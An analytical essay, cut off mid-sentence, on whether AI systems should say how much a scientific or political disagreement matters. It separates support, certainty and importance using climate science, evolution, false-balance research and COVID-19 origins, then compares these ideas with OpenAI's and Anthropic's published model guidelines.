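# Should AI systems say how much a disagreement matters?

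## What does it mean for a disagreement to matter?

A contested question is one that informed people answer in incompatible ways. The consequences of answering such questions vary enormously. One answer might force a whole science to start again, while another would only require a few specialists to correct a footnote. Many people now take their questions to AI systems, which have to describe the disagreement when a question is contested. They can say who holds which view and how strong the evidence is. They can also say how much the disagreement matters, though it is not obvious what that would mean.

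### One question, three disputes

Suppose a user asks whether scientists disagree about climate change. At least three disputes would fit the question.

The user may be wondering whether humans are the main cause of recent warming. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate that the planet was on average 1.26 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than in 1850–1900, and that human activity caused 1.24 °C of that warming, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. The human contribution can exceed the total because natural factors may have cooled the planet slightly. Even at the bottom of the range, people would account for about four-fifths of the warming, so the scientific dispute over whether they are the main cause is settled.

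Scientists are much less settled on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the rise in average temperature once the planet has fully adjusted to twice the CO2. The extra gas traps heat at some rate F. As the surface warms, the planet sheds more heat to space, and λ is the change in the heat balance per degree of warming (a negative number, by convention). Warming stops when the two effects cancel out, so F + λΔT = 0, and the sensitivity is ΔT = −F/λ. Scientists disagree mostly about λ. If it is close to zero, the planet has to warm a lot before it balances again.

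Estimates of climate sensitivity have ranged from about 2 to 5 °C since a 1979 report, according to *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026), which itself derives a value near 3 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the science, gives a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) starts from that range and asks why the uncertainty has lasted so long. Recent work has not settled the question. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026), a statistical analysis, estimates a value below 3 °C. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, say with more than 99 per cent confidence that the true value is substantially above 3 °C. Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026),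 in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity*, find that models with moderate sensitivity best reproduce the size of the Earth's present energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it takes in and the heat it gives off.

Researchers also disagree about whether the Arctic, which is warming faster than the rest of the globe, is making severe winters further south more frequent. Niiler (2026), in *What's up with this big freeze?*, reports the proposed mechanism, in which a warming Arctic can stretch the polar vortex, the ring of high winds that normally confines the cold air, and so disturb the jet stream. Revkin, in *Extreme Winter Weather in a Human-Heated Climate*, cites Jacob Chalif, whose 2025 study found that the jet stream was at least as wavy in earlier decades of the twentieth century as it has been recently. Natural variability could therefore produce the same pattern,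 although that does not show that it did. A review by Hanna and co-authors (2024) treats it as unresolved whether Arctic warming and severe winters are physically linked or merely coincide. BBC Science Focus' *Why do we still get major snowstorms in a warming world?* (2026) also describes the matter as up for debate.

An answer that only lists the sides might read: "Some scientists attribute the warming to people, and others to natural variation. Some put climate sensitivity below 3 °C, and others well above it. Some think a warming Arctic causes harsher winters, and others think the link is a coincidence." Because the answer presents all three disagreements in the same way, a reader who knew nothing else could reasonably conclude that all of climate science is in dispute.

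Part of the trouble is false balance, which means presenting positions as comparable when they are not. Reporting how many experts hold each position would fix some of that, but it would not help with the disputes over climate sensitivity and the Arctic, where experts really are divided and the evidence really is incomplete. An answer could report all this faithfully and still leave the reader unable to tell that the sensitivity dispute affects nearly every projection of future warming, while the Arctic dispute affects projections of cold spells in certain regions. Di Liberto briefly addressed this problem in *The Atmosphere and Arctic Sea Ice*, an article for the US weather agency NOAA. Before describing the Arctic debate, he told readers that it was not about whether people cause climate change, because they do.

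### Support, certainty and importance

The list leaves out several things. *Support* is how the experts or the public divide among the answers. *Certainty* is how strongly the evidence favours one answer, regardless of who holds it. *Importance* is how much would change if one answer were true rather than another.

Support and certainty are easy to confuse, because experts tend to follow the evidence. Hansen and Kharecha's 99 per cent is a claim about certainty. Many of their colleagues disagree, which is a fact about support. The disagreement does not refute them, although an outsider would be sensible to give it some weight. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, attributes to Karl Popper the blunter view that the number, faith and vocal energy of a theory's supporters have nothing to do with whether it is true.

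How much a disagreement matters does not depend on how evenly people are split or how much evidence is missing. William James (1907), in *What Pragmatism Means*, recalls a camping trip on which his companions argued about a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man circles the tree, but the squirrel keeps moving too, so that the trunk is always between them. The man clearly goes round the tree, but the campers disagreed about whether he also goes round the squirrel. James says they were evenly split. No evidence was missing, because they agreed about who had moved where, and nobody's plans depended on the answer.

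David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* uses, for another purpose, the question of whether the number of odd digits in the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. Nobody can compute that many digits, and nothing favours either answer. But people don't argue about it, and the answer would make no practical difference. By contrast, experts overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing global warming, and the evidence is strong, but a great deal would change if they were wrong. Anyone who judged importance by the amount of quarrelling or doubt would rank the squirrel and the digits above the cause of global warming.

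### What would change?

James settled the squirrel dispute by asking what his friends meant by "going round". If they meant passing from the north of the squirrel to its east, south and west, the man does go round it. If they meant being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him. James offered this as a small example of a general test. By that test, a dispute is idle if we can't find any practical difference it would make to anyone whether one answer or the other were true.

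The test is a good one, but a conclusion that a disagreement makes no difference is only as reliable as the search for a difference. James took his scientific example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Chemists had long argued about whether certain compounds contain a hydrogen atom that oscillates inside the molecule or are unstable mixtures of two forms. Ostwald declared that no experimental fact could possibly differ between the two views, and compared the quarrel to one over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. In 1911, a few years after James's lecture, Ludwig Knorr cooled one such compound and isolated its two forms, showing that the dispute did have experimental consequences.

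James's test also gives only a yes or a no. We can use it to dismiss the dispute about the squirrel, but not to rank a disagreement about climate sensitivity against one about Arctic winters. Putting numbers on such a ranking is a separate problem. Asking what would be affected by resolving each disagreement helps show what the ranking should measure.

A disagreement can matter because of its effect on other beliefs. The *structural importance* of a question is how many of a field's other claims depend on the answer. A question is *core* if many do and *peripheral* if few do. The idea owes a good deal to Lakatos, who held that a scientific research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. He illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from the path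 predicted by Newton's laws. A Newtonian keeps the laws, proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one, and builds a bigger telescope to find it. When the telescope finds nothing, he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet and sends up a satellite to detect it. The satellite detects no cloud, so he questions its instruments. Physicists could give up any of these assumptions without much damage to the rest of physics, but if they gave up the law of gravitation, they would have to give up most of the rest too.

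This stubbornness can be scientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos required a programme to keep making new predictions that come true, as Newton's did with the return of Halley's comet, and not merely explain away its failures.

Lakatos's hard core is not quite the same as structural importance. A claim belongs to the hard core because researchers have decided to protect it, and they can misjudge how much depends on it. Lakatos gives the example of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. When measurements contradicted this, Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades purifying them. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation. The obstacle was an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to dispute: that chemical methods can separate any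 two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school eventually dropped this assumption, but a list of the important disagreements in chemistry drawn up in 1860 would probably not have mentioned it.

*Practical importance* is how much the answer would change what a person should do. It can differ from structural importance. When Einstein's theory of gravitation replaced Newton's, it overturned the core of a highly successful theory, but people who build bridges went on calculating loads as before. In the Arctic dispute, either answer would require little revision to climate science. But Lab Manager, a trade magazine, noted that the results of one study that found a physical link could give people in Asia and Canada longer warning of extreme cold, which matters a good deal to anyone who runs a power grid there.

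Climate sensitivity is a core question by any measure, but people disagree about whether it has much practical importance. In *Climate Sensitivity*, a personal newsletter, Rovang argues that almost nothing about what we ought to do would change if the figure turned out to be three degrees rather than four. The Open University's *The disagreement between two climate scientists that will decide our future* says instead that if James Hansen's higher figures are right, cutting net emissions to zero by mid-century is no longer enough.

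They seem to be talking about different decisions. Forster and colleagues estimate how much more CO2 the world can emit and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. From 1.5 they subtract the 1.24 °C of warming humans have already caused and the 0.10 °C expected from sources other than CO2, which leaves 0.16 °C. They divide this by the warming per trillion tonnes of CO2, a quantity closely related to climate sensitivity, for which their median estimate is 0.45 °C. The result is about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the past decade. Emissions since then, with a small allowance for effects such as thawing permafrost, use up some 220 billion. After rounding, 130 billion tonnes remain, or a little over three years of emissions at the current rate. If the warming per trillion tonnes is instead 0.60 °C, less than 50 billion tonnes remain, or not much more than one year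 of emissions. So Rovang is right that the exact figure hardly matters to someone deciding whether to cut emissions at all, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding how large the remaining budget is. A question has practical importance only relative to a decision, so an answer that calls a dispute "important" is incomplete unless it says for whom.

The *stakes* of a disagreement are a separate matter. They are the size of the gain or loss from acting on a right or wrong answer. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the uncertainty about sensitivity as the foundation of climate risk, and a world that warms by four degrees per doubling of CO2 would suffer far more than one that warms by three. If Rovang is right, the stakes are enormous but the best policy is the same either way. For a tourist who wonders which of two buses goes to the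 museum, the answer completely determines what she should do, but she would lose only twenty minutes by choosing the wrong one.

### Disputes about words

Some disagreements seem more important than they are, because the parties agree about the facts and differ only over a word. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. To detect such disputes, he proposes the method of elimination, in which the parties stop using the suspect word and look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find something, the dispute is substantive; otherwise, it is probably verbal. For example, people arguing about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer would still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife, even if they stopped using the word "murderer". But people arguing about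 whether Pluto is a planet would struggle to find anything to disagree about without the word "planet".

One known problem with the method is that a word may express an idea so basic that nothing else in the language can replace it. If "good" were our only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. The result also depends on who is arguing, since one pair of people may disagree about a sentence because of the facts, and another pair because they use its words differently.

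A verbal disagreement can still be important. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) observes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. Chalmers is careful about when that applies, because what counts as "marriage" or "murder" may in some sense be a question about words, but the answer can make a serious difference to people's lives. A disagreement about the digits of pi, by contrast, is purely factual but has no practical consequences.

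The climate disputes are also partly verbal. One study estimates sensitivity at about 1.64 °C, which appears to contradict higher estimates. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* mentions that some researchers argue the low number reflects the planet's early response to CO2, not its final one. To the extent that they are right, the two sides are using one name for different quantities. The user's original question can be clarified in the same way. Describing what scientists disagree about without using the phrase "climate change" separates the disputes over cause, sensitivity and winter weather, which differ greatly in how much they matter.

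An AI system answering a user's question can say who holds which view in each dispute and how good the evidence is. Should it also say how much each dispute matters, and could it judge that well enough for the user to rely on its judgment?

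## What goes wrong when an answer only lists the sides?

A list of positions can mislead readers even when every entry is accurate. It can create false balance, or lead readers to mistake a dispute about part of a subject for a dispute about the whole. Researchers have measured false balance in newspapers and in experiments. They have paid less attention to the second problem, but it has a long history in the public argument over evolution.

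### Balance in the newspapers

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories they found about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the sampled stories, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming. In 53 per cent of those 340, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which came closest to what climate scientists thought. The rest split almost evenly between stories that mentioned only the human contribution and stories that emphasised doubts about it.

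Boykoff and Boykoff do not accuse the reporters of pushing an opinion. Journalists learn to give both sides a hearing, and the habit is convenient for someone who lacks the time and expertise to check a scientific claim. In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution. Balanced stories became common from 1990, as the issue grew more political and a small group of sceptics became influential in the press. Newspapers therefore began to portray scientists as evenly divided while the scientists were becoming more confident.

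The study also covers 367 stories about what to do about global warming. In 78 per cent of them, reporters gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the coverage of the science was falsely balanced, but objects that the paper fails to separate what the science says from what ought to be done. This seems right, because whether a balance is false depends on which question it concerns. Climate scientists know best why the planet is warming, but that does not make them the authorities on how much a country should pay to slow it. A reporter who gave two policies equal space may have accurately described a real political disagreement.

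Other researchers kept citing the 2004 paper for years, often as evidence that the problem persisted. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) tested whether it had in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* They sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries, and excluded 2,194 that took no view on the causes of climate change. Of the remaining 2,662, 90 per cent represented the scientific consensus accurately. Only 150, or just under 6 per cent, were falsely balanced, and another 113 denied or played down the human contribution.

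The two counts are not strictly comparable. The later one includes letters and editorials, while the earlier one covered only news. One of the later study's examples of accurate coverage is a report on a senator's plans for a climate bill, and the quoted passage assumes human-caused warming without discussing it. Such an article is accurate, but it does not show a reporter choosing not to quote a sceptic. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole fall from 53 per cent to 6 per cent. Some newspapers did much worse than others. In the *Toronto Star*, 97 per cent of the relevant articles were accurate, compared with only 71 per cent in Canada's *National Post*.

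False balance still occurs in the news. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, gives an example from coverage of a US government announcement about paracetamol and autism in September 2025. Some reporters presented the president's warnings and the scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. Chatbots now answer many of the same questions and can make the same mistake.

### Does it help to give the numbers?

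An obvious remedy is for journalists to describe the competing views and also say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. The communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody calls this weight-of-evidence reporting. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers could still be misled when told how the experts divide.

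Participants in Koehler's first set of experiments estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films on a scale from 0 to 100. Critics had largely praised five of the films and were divided about the other five. Everyone saw a table showing how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. Given the table, the excerpts should have made no difference, but the participants who read them distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones.

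Koehler ran this experiment three times. The gap between the groups was 0.29 standard deviations in the first run, 0.35 in the second and 0.59 in the third, when participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. The differences in the scores themselves were small. In the first run, for example, participants who had read the excerpts gave the good films an average of 88.4, against 90.0 from those who had seen only the table. People's general impression changed much more. When asked afterwards whether critics tended to agree, participants in the third run who had read the extreme excerpts rated agreement about 1.1 standard deviations lower than those who had seen only the tables.

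Koehler then ran an experiment on economics with 393 participants. Each saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on some statements. For example, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. It was split on others, such as whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, where 38 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. In half the conditions, participants also saw a comment from one economist on each side. The comments hardly affected how much agreement people perceived on the divisive statements, but they lowered perceived agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists accepted. They also made people less willing to say that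 economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was again modest, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

Two comments can influence even someone who has the full count. One explanation Koehler suggests is that people fail to allow for how a comment was chosen. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a cruel prison guard. Even those who knew that the interviewer had picked him for his unusual cruelty drew conclusions about prison guards in general. Similarly, readers may know that an economist belongs to the 2 per cent and still treat the economist's comment as half of the debate.

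Imundo and Rapp found a more encouraging result on climate change in *When Fairness is Flawed* (2021). In three experiments, they showed people contrarian views, either alone or paired with the consensus view. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) gives the example "climate change is not a problem." People who read the contrarian views thought that experts agreed less, even when the contrarian had no expertise or the claim was paired with a climate scientist's. But participants who then read a statement about the weight of expert opinion showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) also found that telling an audience how experts divide can reduce the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

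These results look inconsistent with Koehler's because the experiments made different comparisons. Everyone in Koehler's studies had the numbers, so he measured how much the conflicting comments weakened their effect. Imundo and Rapp measured whether a statement about the consensus could offset the damage done by a contrarian. Both findings can be right, since a reader who sees the contrarian and the consensus statement may end up better informed than before, but still somewhat worse informed than a reader who saw only the statement.

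False balance does not always change minds. *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?* reports survey experiments from around the 2020 US presidential election in which falsely balanced reports about voter fraud had largely no effect on people's beliefs about it. Koehler chose unnamed films and technical economics partly so that participants would have few strong opinions, and he left open what would happen when they did. Balanced coverage probably does the most harm to people who have not made up their minds and rely on the report to learn what experts think.

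### The quarrel among the evolutionists

When experts really are divided, readers can learn exactly how they divide and still misunderstand what they are divided about. This happened with evolution.

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium. Biologists had generally expected species to change slowly and steadily. Eldredge and Gould argued that most species in the fossil record change very little for millions of years, and that new ones appear in comparatively brief bursts, usually when a small population splits off. A burst could still take tens of thousands of years, long enough for a great many generations of snails. Other biologists disputed how common the pattern was and whether it required any change to Darwin's theory.

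Creationists, who believe that God created living things separately, presented the argument as evidence that scientists were losing faith in evolution. Contributors to the TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist claims, describe punctuated equilibrium as one of the richest sources of misleading quotations. The idea that scientists were losing faith in evolution also reached people who had probably never heard of punctuated equilibrium. While campaigning for president in 1980, Ronald Reagan told an audience in Dallas that evolution was only a theory and that scientists had recently challenged it.

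Gould (1981), in *Evolution as Fact and Theory*, replied that this confused the fact of evolution with theories about its mechanism. He called it a fact that living species descend from earlier ones because the evidence is so strong that it would be perverse to withhold assent. Theories of how they changed can compete without casting doubt on that fact, just as apples kept falling while physicists decided between Newton and Einstein. Gould was particularly annoyed that creationists quoted him as admitting that there were no transitional fossils. He had said that they were generally lacking between one species and the next, as his theory would predict, but abundant between larger groups, such as reptiles and mammals.

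The creationists' argument differs from false balance because biologists really were arguing, with capable people on both sides. An accurate count of how many favoured each side would only have confirmed that evolutionists were divided. The audience needed to know how much of biology depended on the outcome. Palaeontologists would have to rethink how long-term trends arise if Eldredge and Gould were right, and could keep the old picture of gradual change if they were wrong, but humans and chimpanzees would share an ancestor in either case.

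The two sides disagreed about how much their dispute mattered. Gould thought that punctuated equilibrium had large consequences for evolutionary theory, while Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), called it a "minor gloss" on Darwinism. But they agreed that the dispute did not cast doubt on evolution itself. In 1995 the biologist John Maynard Smith wrote that his colleagues tended to regard Gould's ideas as too confused to bother with, but thought they should not criticise him in public because he was "at least on our side against the creationists".

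In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, made a more general version of the creationists' argument when it voted six to three to make pupils aware of "gaps/problems in Darwin's theory" and of alternatives, including intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. Parents sued, and in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005) Judge John Jones of the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania concluded that intelligent design was not science and that the policy was an unconstitutional endorsement of religion.

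Jones wrote that Darwin's theory is imperfect, but that its imperfections were no pretext for bringing an untestable religious alternative into the science classroom (Education Week, 2005). He also rejected the assumption that a problem for evolution automatically supports design. The board had required a statement to pupils that singled out evolution for doubt. In a passage quoted in Education Week's *How the Judge Called It* (2006), Jones found that this misrepresented the theory's status in the scientific community. Every theory has unsolved problems, but pupils who heard only about evolution's would naturally suppose that these were unusually serious.

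A description of punctuated equilibrium could have prevented much of this confusion with one sentence explaining that the biologists who disagree about how fast species change all accept that species evolved. The NOAA article on Arctic winters similarly makes clear what is not in dispute.

### What the BBC and Wikipedia ask of editors

Editors have tried to write rules against these mistakes. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* recounts that critics had long attacked the BBC for setting contrarians against experts on settled matters. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, published a review of the BBC's science coverage. The geneticist Steve Jones, who wrote the main assessment, thought the coverage was generally good, but that some programme makers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and so gave marginal opinions too much attention. As an example,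 he imagined a presenter who hears a mathematician say that two and two make four and a campaigner insist that they make five, then concludes that the answer is probably about four and a half but the debate goes on.

The BBC could have avoided this under its existing guidelines, which required only *due* impartiality, meaning impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject and to what the audience expects. In a 2014 follow-up, which Koehler quotes, the Trust asked journalists to establish where "the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make that clear to audiences. The BBC's internal guidance on climate change, which became public in 2018, told staff that impartiality did not require them to invite somewho denied the existence of climate change, but that sceptics might have a place in discussions of how fast the climate will change or what governments should do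 about it. Under this guidance, journalists have to work out which dispute is under discussion before deciding who should take part.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is more explicit about proportions. Under its rule on *due weight*, an article should represent every significant viewpoint in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A view held by a tiny minority may deserve no mention outside an article about the view itself. The main article on the Earth, for instance, does not present the flat Earth as a rival theory. Editors must judge prominence by reliable published sources, not by a view's popularity with the public or among themselves. Due weight therefore reflects how much support a view has among the people whose work counts as reliable.

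The same policy has a less famous rule on *balancing aspects*, under which editors should not give too much space to minor aspects of a subject, even when everything they write is true, neutral and well sourced. An editor who filled half of a politician's biography with one unfortunate remark would break this rule without misrepresenting anyone's opinion. In an article on evolution, due weight keeps creationism from appearing as a scientific competitor and divides the discussion of punctuated equilibrium fairly between Gould and his critics. The rule on aspects governs how much of the article should be about punctuated equilibrium.

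That is closer to a judgment of importance, but it still falls short of one. Editors are supposed to give each aspect as much weight as reliable sources give it, but they can observe only how much people have written about it. Scholars write a great deal about questions that are unresolved or fashionable, and little about assumptions that everybody shares. The rule would not have helped anyone spot the unexamined assumption that defeated Prout's followers. Readers also have to infer the ranking from the length of each section. A long section might mean that the dispute affects the entire field, or only that it is complicated.

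### When experts close a question too early

Accusations of false balance can also end arguments that ought to continue. Critics' usual example is the origin of COVID-19. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning suggestions of a non-natural origin as conspiracy theories. A month later, Andersen and colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Many journalists considered the matter settled. A *Washington Post* headline called the idea of a laboratory origin a debunked conspiracy theory, and in early 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said the virus was man-made. Anyone who had given the two hypotheses equal time could easily have been accused of false balance.

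The question was still open. In May 2021, 18 scientists led by Jesse Bloom wrote in *Science* that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable. They complained that a joint study by China and the World Health Organization had not given the two theories balanced consideration. Facebook lifted its ban within weeks, and the *Post* corrected its headline. More recent assessments have not settled the question. In a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey of 168 experts, published in 2024, the average probability was 77 per cent for a natural origin and 21 per cent for a research accident. In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory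 leak, partly because China had not supplied the data the group had requested.

Defenders of weight-of-evidence reporting can reply that nobody had weighed the evidence properly. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger's advice that reporters should apportion weight "according to the balance of evidence". In early 2020 there was very little evidence to weigh. No one had found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak, or shown that a laboratory held the virus beforehand. An accurate report would have said that most virologists thought a natural origin more likely, but had hardly any direct evidence either way. That would not have been false balance, because it would not have presented the two origins as equally likely.

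Commentators also conflated several hypotheses. The virus's genome gave scientists some reason to doubt that anybody had engineered it, but much less reason to doubt that a researcher had caught a natural virus while collecting or studying samples. People who dismissed every laboratory scenario because the bioweapon story was implausible made much the same mistake as the creationists, who treated a problem with one account of how evolution works as a problem with evolution itself.

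The reply is good, but it asks a lot of reporters, who rely on expert opinion because they can't weigh the evidence themselves. A journalist who followed the BBC Trust's advice in the spring of 2020 and looked for the weight of scientific agreement would have found a confident letter in *The Lancet*. Any rule based on expert support will fail when experts are more confident than their evidence warrants, and outsiders will struggle to notice when that happens.

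Asking how much depended on the origin of the virus would have helped. The origin made almost no difference to a doctor treating patients in 2020, but it mattered a great deal to a government deciding which experiments on dangerous viruses to permit. Even a one-in-five chance of a laboratory accident would be a strong reason for that government to tighten the rules and keep investigating.

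## What are AI systems told to do with contested questions, and what do they do?

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a constitution. Both companies warn that their models do not always follow these documents, but the documents are still good evidence of how the companies want a model to answer a contested question.

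### Attention in proportion

OpenAI (2025) covers contested questions in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, in a section titled "Assume an objective point of view". The model's response should depend on the kind of question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should go by the evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI explains that an assistant is there to help humanity, not to shape it. The model should still say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

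OpenAI says that on a topic with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to Wikipedia's rule on due weight, except that OpenAI names two standards: acceptance, which we have been calling support, and evidential support, which we have been calling certainty.

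The two standards usually agree, but OpenAI does not explain what to do when they don't. They conflicted over the origin of COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, when experts were more certain than the evidence justified. A model answering questions at the time could have given the laboratory hypotheses one sentence, because few experts accepted them, or a third of the answer, because the evidence did not exclude them. Either answer would arguably have been proportionate.

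The rule also covers only how a model should divide its attention among the views on a question, not how it should divide its attention among questions. A model could follow the rule perfectly within each of the three climate disputes, and the user would still not learn which of them affects the rest of climate science.

One of OpenAI's sample answers, to a question about whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, has a similar gap. The approved answer explains that higher taxes could pay for public services and might be fairer, but could also discourage investment or drive rich people abroad. It ends by observing that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and social values. It does not mention how economists divide or how large any of these effects might be, and it does not help the user work out which disagreement to care about. If it turned out that rich people rarely move abroad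 to avoid tax, someone who opposed the increase because they expected rich people to leave ought to reconsider, but someone who thinks it unjust to tax the rich at higher rates would have no reason to.

Other samples do depend on a sense of what matters. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI rejects an answer that says yes but dwells on the nation's failings and the work that remains. It objects to the answer's "heavy-handed emphasis", not to any false statement. Wikipedia's rule on balancing aspects is similar. In another sample, the user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI wants the model to say yes, and counts a long answer about how complex the question is as a violation.

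Few people would struggle with either case, so the samples offer little guidance on harder ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes the same complaint about many of the examples OpenAI has added since. He argues that their answers are overdetermined, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

### What the 2026 revisions changed

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI dropped most of its rules about style but kept objectivity as a default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they want to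 hear (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). Mowshowitz found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar", so the older wording on proportion is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's intentions.

Some of the revisions indirectly affect whether a model says how much a disagreement matters. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Suppose a user asks why biologists still teach evolution when they can't agree on punctuated equilibrium. The biologists do disagree, but the question implies that their disagreement threatens evolution itself. To correct that premise, a model has to explain how little of the theory is in dispute.

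The October version also tells the model to think about how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's example is a person who might later regret sending an angry email. A model could apply the same advice to a contested question by pointing out that neither answer would affect the user's decision, which would be a judgment of practical importance. But OpenAI offers the advice to help people reflect on their choices, not to describe disagreements.

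According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI revised the spec partly because models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Deciding how much a dispute matters appears to be one of those situations.

### The ban on selective emphasis

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) aims for people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair. On political and social topics, Claude should be even-handed by default, give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and generally not volunteer its own opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent multiple perspectives.

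The condition about consensus helps prevent false balance, because it does not require Claude to present two sides on whether people are warming the planet. But it does not distinguish among questions that lack consensus, so Claude gets the same instruction for climate sensitivity and Arctic winters.

The constitution's passage on honesty goes further and says Claude should not create false impressions by any means, including technically true statements, misleading implication and "selective emphasis". OpenAI's Model Spec similarly lists selective emphasis among the ways a model might steer a user towards its own agenda. OpenAI also counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission.

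Rules against misleading emphasis come closest to requiring a judgment of importance. Every answer emphasises something, so these rules only make sense if there is some standard for how much emphasis each thing deserves. An answer with four paragraphs on Arctic winters and one line on the cause of global warming would mislead a newcomer even if every sentence were true. To avoid writing it, a model has to judge, at least roughly, that the cause of global warming matters more than Arctic winters.

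Neither company explains how a model should work this out or asks it to tell the user its conclusion. A cautious model might even read the same rules as a reason to say nothing. Telling a user that a political dispute is minor draws attention away from it, and anyone who thinks the dispute is major will call that steering.

It may be unfair to fault the constitution for leaving this out, because Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and hope that Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rule they might have written. They also ask it to consider the goals behind a request. A parent who asks whether doctors disagree about the vaccination schedule may want to know whether to keep next week's appointment, and a helpful answer would tell her whether the disagreement should affect that decision. Claude can therefore say how much a disagreement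 matters without breaking any of these rules, and sometimes not saying so would serve the user badly. But this is an inference from general principles, and a developer who wants a model to do this reliably would do better to ask for it explicitly.

### Rules for the government's suppliers

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily find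 out about them.

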